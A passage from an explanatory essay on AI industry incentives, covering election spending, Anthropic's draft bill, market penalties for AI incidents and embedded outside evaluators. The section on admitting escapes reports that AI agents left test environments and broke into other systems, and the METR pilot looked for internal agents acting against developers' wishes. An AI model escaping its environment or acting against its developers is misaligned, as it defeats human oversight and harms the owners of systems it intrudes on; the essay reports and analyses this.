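| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Significant backing from Anthropic; $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on Alex Bores's campaign | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

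Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it not use the money for elections. Citing Sledge's investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

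The biggest fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to the issue. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either side supported lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

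But election results may not show the money's main effect. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes one aim as punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules. If other lawmakers saw what happened to Bores and decided not to propose a bill, nobody would know. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that the money also went to state elections, on both sides of the debate.

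Public First's spending doesn't fit Olson's simple case, because a company with a large stake was paying for more regulation. That may help the public, but it also means much of the debate was between two parts of the AI industry. Many voters wanted things that neither network offered.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico as noting that this language resembles California's existing law,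 but calls the bill a bad joke.

Under the bill, the government would have to prove the danger in court, and the outside evaluators who test models would not need a license, The Next Web reported. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had turned ideas it had promoted for months into legislative language because policymakers asked to see them. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on slowing the frontier, were too new to put into law. Anthropic also said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

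In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company circulating a bill is asking for what is in it. An early draft also influences later bargaining, because if Anthropic asks for little, lawmakers who want more will look extreme.

Anthropic had a respectable reason to want a high bar. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalls that in June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government then shut down Anthropic's own models without publishing any criteria. After that, even a company that sincerely wanted regulation might insist that officials convince a judge before blocking a model. But the imminent-risk requirement would make it hard to stop a model with serious but uncertain dangers,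 the kind Amodei usually warns about.

### Are the warnings a bid for favorable rules?

Skeptics suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe because it is good for business. Some think the warnings advertise how powerful the products are. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. The article, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), notes that the warnings came before elections and planned stock market listings, and that the companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own oversight.

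A more specific charge is that the companies want rules only they can afford. Suppose every developer must pay $100 million a year for audits. That is about 0.15 percent of sales for a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $200 million. If three such startups close and the large company takes over their customers, it gains $600 million in revenue and pays $100 million for audits.

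This charge can be true even if no one is lying. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans increased illegal liquor sales. The same company could play both parts, sincerely fearing a catastrophe while preferring the remedies that burden it least. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, points to a gap between the fear and the remedies in September. Amodei warned that AI models might soon be able to take over the entire internet, but Legum considered the proposed remedies relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Anthropic's short delays came two months later.

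Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the field's highest prize with him, also turned to activism. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in stock when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it. (The third winner of that prize, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.)

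Alexander also shows that some company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products or obtain favorable rules. Such a plot also looks risky, since Anthropic helped persuade officials that its models were dangerous and then, in June, lost the right to sell them for 19 days.

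But Alexander's evidence is about what people believe about the danger, not which rules they ask for. Someone who has feared superintelligence since 2013 can still write a bill that suits the company they now run. In the race models, firms also want common rules whether or not they care about the public. And outside experts can share the companies' fears without endorsing the remedies the companies propose.

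The skeptics' argument has gaps too. The audit example works only if small companies must pay as much as large ones, but the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by size. Anthropic's draft sets a high bar for government action, so it looks more like a request for mild rules than an attempt to shut out startups. If so, the company's financial interest would explain why its proposals are weaker than its warnings, but not why it gives the warnings.

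Companies also have mixed motives. At OpenAI, Altman has called for regulation and independent tests before release, while Brockman, the company's president, has helped pay for the campaign for light rules. Alexander quotes an account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI, where an adviser hired by Amodei explained how developers might avoid a dangerous arms race. The adviser remembered Brockman repeatedly asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

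## What pushes companies towards caution

A developer that cares only about winning still has reasons to be careful. Customers can refuse to pay for an unreliable product, investors can sell their shares, and a bad enough accident might lead governments to shut down the whole industry. These pressures are strongest when people notice the harm quickly and can tell which company caused it.

### Customers who lose money from mistakes

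Businesses care about errors in the software they buy because errors cost them money. McLemore and Mihov (2025) combined bank supervisors' data on losses at large American banking companies with data on how many of the companies' staff had AI skills. Companies that invested more in AI lost more per dollar of assets through fraud by outsiders, trouble with clients and system failures. The difference was larger where risk management was weak. Some of it may arise because companies that rush into AI take other risks too, but losses like these give a bank reason to pay for a dependable model.

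However, the bank will pay only to prevent its own losses. In an invented example, a bank's AI makes a million decisions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong, and a better model would halve the errors. If each error costs the bank $300 in refunds and staff time, the bank will pay up to $150,000 a year more for the better model. If each error also costs somebody outside the bank $500, the better model would save those people $250,000 a year, but the supplier earns nothing for protecting them.

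### Bad publicity

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and selected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot's answers could hurt the organization that deployed it. In almost 90 percent of cases, the main harm was to the organization's reputation. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and the organization often took the chatbot offline. But 69 percent of incidents led to no change in how the chatbot operated. The sample contains only failures that became public, so it exaggerates the role of reputation and misses problems that companies fixed quietly.

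The most expensive incident in the collection was a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of its parent company, Alphabet. Investors may have cared less about the error than about Google falling behind Microsoft, which was adding a chatbot to its own search engine that week. If so, the fall gave Google a reason to hurry. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026) describes a similar reaction in early 2026, when some European data and software companies lost more than a tenth of their market value after new AI tools for professional services came out, although nobody had accused those companies of hurting anyone.

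### What share prices reveal

Researchers measure market penalties with event studies, which compare a share's return around an incident with the return expected had the incident not happened. The difference is the abnormal return. If the market is flat and a share that normally moves with it falls 1.3 percent, its abnormal return is −1.3 percent.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Losses were larger for small companies and for more recent failures. Investors reacted most to inaccurate systems, followed by unsafe systems, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. This order fits the incentive argument, because customers notice wrong answers, while an unfair hiring system hurts applicants who did not choose it.

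According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Tianqi Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have accounted for the risk when they read the warning, in which case the share price fell earlier. But if they ignored a routine warning and later reacted less to the incident because the company had warned them, the company reduced its penalty without making anything safer.

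*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21 percent. But it covers only five firms, and the average would be the same if one firm lost 85 percent and the other four lost 5 percent each.

Data breaches provide a better-studied comparison. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89 percent. They could not distinguish this overall loss from zero after accounting for two sources of uncertainty. Incidents make share prices more volatile, and the shares of similar companies tend to move together. Earlier studies had treated such losses as statistically significant. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion.

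Market discipline should work relatively well for breaches, since the victims are often customers and American law usually requires the company to notify them. Yet a 1.3 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its shareholders about $19.5 billion at the offer price, less than the $35 billion that a three-month delay would cost them by the earlier calculation. Shareholders who cared only about money would therefore reject the delay even if it were certain to prevent the breach.

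Most penalties are smaller still. Muktadir-Al-Mukit's *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (2026) analyzed 44,859 news items about companies' environmental, social and governance failures and found losses of up to $89.78 million, or 0.006 percent of Anthropic's value at its listing. Sasha Romanosky's 2016 study of more than 12,000 cyber events, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found a median cost to the firm of $170,000, close to a typical annual budget for computer security. A firm that expects to lose only that much has little reason to spend more on security.

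Investors might also demand a higher return from companies exposed to AI risks, which would make it more expensive for those companies to raise money. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested this with 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, sorted by type of risk. Only misinformation risk had a consistent effect on returns. The paper suggests this was because heavy coverage signaled clearer policy. If so, investors may have feared unpredictable rules more than harm to the public.

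### Staff, insurers and the fear of one disaster

Staff can react to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, because they see test results that customers and investors don't. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Losing scarce researchers to a rival is expensive, which gives companies a reason to address their concerns. But if the most worried people leave, those who remain may put less pressure on management.

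Insurers currently put little pressure on companies to be cautious. Clyde & Co reports that insurers increasingly exclude or limit cover for failures of autonomous systems, so companies bear more of the loss but have no insurer inspecting their precautions.

The fear that one disaster would close the industry could matter much more. In Baker's example, eliminating a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe is worth $40 million to the company that might cause it. If the catastrophe would also ruin four rivals of the same size, eliminating the risk would be worth another $160 million to them combined. Together, the rivals would then have four times as much reason as the company to make sure it was careful, if they could inspect the company.

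### How airlines and nuclear operators became careful

American nuclear companies began checking one another's safety after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Orders for reactors had already been falling, and after the accident they stopped for almost three decades. Within nine months, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit each plant and grade it. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium and embarrasses its chief executive in front of other chief executives. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about this system *Hostages of Each Other*. US law also makes reactor owners help pay the damages from a serious accident at another owner's plant.

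Careful operation was also profitable. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their potential output around 1980, but have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s, partly because well-run plants have fewer unexpected shutdowns. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, safety and revenue helped each other, so managers who wanted either had a reason to pursue both.

Airlines also became safer. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Crashes kill paying customers and crew and are widely reported, and investigators publish the cause. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that an airline's share price fell after crashes it had caused, but not significantly after other crashes, so this market pressure depended on investors knowing who was to blame.

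Aviation and nuclear power did not become safe through market pressure alone, since companies need government approval before they can carry passengers or start a reactor. Competition can still outweigh both market pressure and regulation. Boeing hurried its 737 MAX to market to compete with a new Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about the plane's flight-control software. The grounding of the plane and its consequences cost the company about $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by the deception.

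AI has some of the same conditions:

| Condition | Airlines and nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers notice harm | Usually at once | Often for wrong answers, seldom for flattery or harm to strangers |
| Outsiders can find the cause | Public investigators examine recorders and wreckage | Developers hold most of the records |
| Government approves the product first | Yes | Mostly voluntary in the United States |
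| One accident hurts every company | Yes | Plausible for a catastrophe, not for everyday errors |
| Safety and sales go together | Often | Often for business tools, less often when safety delays a launch |
| Designs stay in use for decades | Yes | No, new models replace old ones within months |

There are few enough frontier AI developers that they could inspect one another, as nuclear companies do. But nuclear companies in different regions rarely compete for customers, so they can share what they learn. An AI developer that lets a rival's inspectors see its training methods might lose its lead.

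### Caution that costs money

Some companies have given up more business for the sake of safety than they had to. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market. Nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic probably did not expect to lose so much by waiting. Anthropic gave up less when it limited its Mythos model to selected organizations in April 2026, because those organizations could still become customers, and calling a model too dangerous for general release also advertises its power.

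Figures on safety spending are rare and hard to compare, because a company can count the same engineer's work as either safety or product development. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the research of a team that Leike helped lead. It dissolved the team the following May. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Kokotajlo told the magazine that of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI, about 16 remained at the company by August 2024. Some of the others moved to rivals, so the industry lost fewer of these people than OpenAI did.

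### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave them equipment and workspace. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

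The arrangement extends a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so that it could look for signs that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company approved what METR could disclose, but METR wrote that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

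OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In November 2026, it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. But those ties may also be part of why METR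 understands the companies so well, and Thompson's overseers would face the same conflict between independence and knowledge of the companies.

However, METR's work has already corrected a public impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement made the speedup sound smaller than the private version did, though it was not false. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy adds rules once AI dramatically accelerates progress.

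Outsiders found the gap and readers learned of it, although much of the evidence remained secret. An evaluator with less access, or one more afraid of losing access, might have missed the gap or ignored it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early talks to become another of Anthropic's evaluators.

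### Admitting that agents escaped

Companies sometimes disclose their AI failures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. But such disclosures are rare, even to investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for 307 AI incidents in the filings of the 21 companies involved and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, found a specific disclosure for only 1.3 percent.

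But an intrusion into somebody else's computer is harder to hide than most failures, because the computer's owner may notice and trace it. The company responsible must either admit the failure or risk being caught. Taking that risk proved expensive for Cruise, a self-driving company then owned mostly by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of misrepresenting its cars' safety, and the company later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

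Disclosure can also help a company. Amodei used the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face to argue for a slower race, in which Anthropic would give up less than if it slowed down alone. But the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both companies that disclosed escapes. If regulators punish companies that report escapes and never discover the ones that hide them, the next developer will have a reason to stay quiet.

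The United States reduces this problem in aviation with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. The system protects pilots from some penalties if they promptly report unintentional mistakes. A similar system for AI would have to exclude deliberate violations and serious harm, or companies could escape responsibility for them by filing a report.

Publicly reporting an escape may also make every developer more careful. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* describes an analysis by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which suggests that courts won't accept "the AI did it" as a defense. Courts will ask what the company could have foreseen, and after two public escapes, any developer would find it hard to argue that a third was unforeseeable.

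The disclosures do not show how often agents escape, since a company might never detect an agent that broke into another part of its own network, or might detect it and not report it. Embedded evaluators could help by publishing the number of unreported incidents they find in the company's internal records.

### Harm that needs no bad incentive

Many AI failures would probably happen even if developers bore all the costs. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76 percent of the incidents in their sample to flaws in the model, 15 percent to deliberate abuse and 9 percent to other technical faults. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation or invented facts. Business customers dislike such errors, so developers already had strong commercial reasons to eliminate them, and they persisted because nobody knew how. Le Jeune and colleagues also tested ten moderation systems on the conversations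 and found large gaps in their protection, so buying the available safeguards would not have solved the problem. (They work for Giskard, which sells tests for AI systems.)

This explains why the models were unreliable, but not why companies released them. A developer that cannot fix a flaw can still keep the product from being used for decisions where the flaw would do the most damage.

Misuse is a larger part of the broader record that Allmendinger and colleagues compiled. Criminals would try to use AI for fraud whatever the developers' motives. How often they succeed depends partly on developers' incentives to build safeguards, and partly on whether any safeguard could have stopped them.

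Honest disagreement can also cause harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a "unilateralist's curse", in which any of several well-meaning parties can take a risky step alone, and the most optimistic one does. If a model should not be released, and each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent with five developers and 65 percent with ten.

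### Telling the explanations apart

The curse and the race both predict more danger as the number of developers grows, but their remedies differ. Sharing evidence should lead developers who are merely mistaken to hold back, but developers in a race may agree about the danger and release anyway. Internal risk estimates from before a launch would help show which was happening.

Another approach is to compare companies with developers that don't seek profit. If academic and nonprofit models invent facts as often as commercial ones of similar ability, the profit motive is unlikely to explain the errors. But nonprofits can have financial motives too. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot, Tessa, offline after it gave users dieting advice. At the time, the charity was closing its human helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionize. A university lab may have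 no product to sell but also no money for a safety team, so a high error rate could reflect its budget.

Openly released models complicate the comparison further, because users can remove the safeguards no matter who built the model. A company may also give a model away to weaken a rival that charges for one. Researchers would therefore need to separate the effect of open release from the effect of the developer's motive, for example by comparing open models from universities with open models from companies.

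Comparisons within one company avoid many of these problems. The same engineers, using the same model, face some errors that hurt customers and others that hurt strangers. If both kinds are equally hard to fix but the company fixes the first much faster, ignorance can't explain the difference. How quickly a company finds a fix also suggests how hard the problem was. X announced a block on Grok's sexualized images within weeks, whereas years of work by competing companies have not stopped chatbots from inventing facts.
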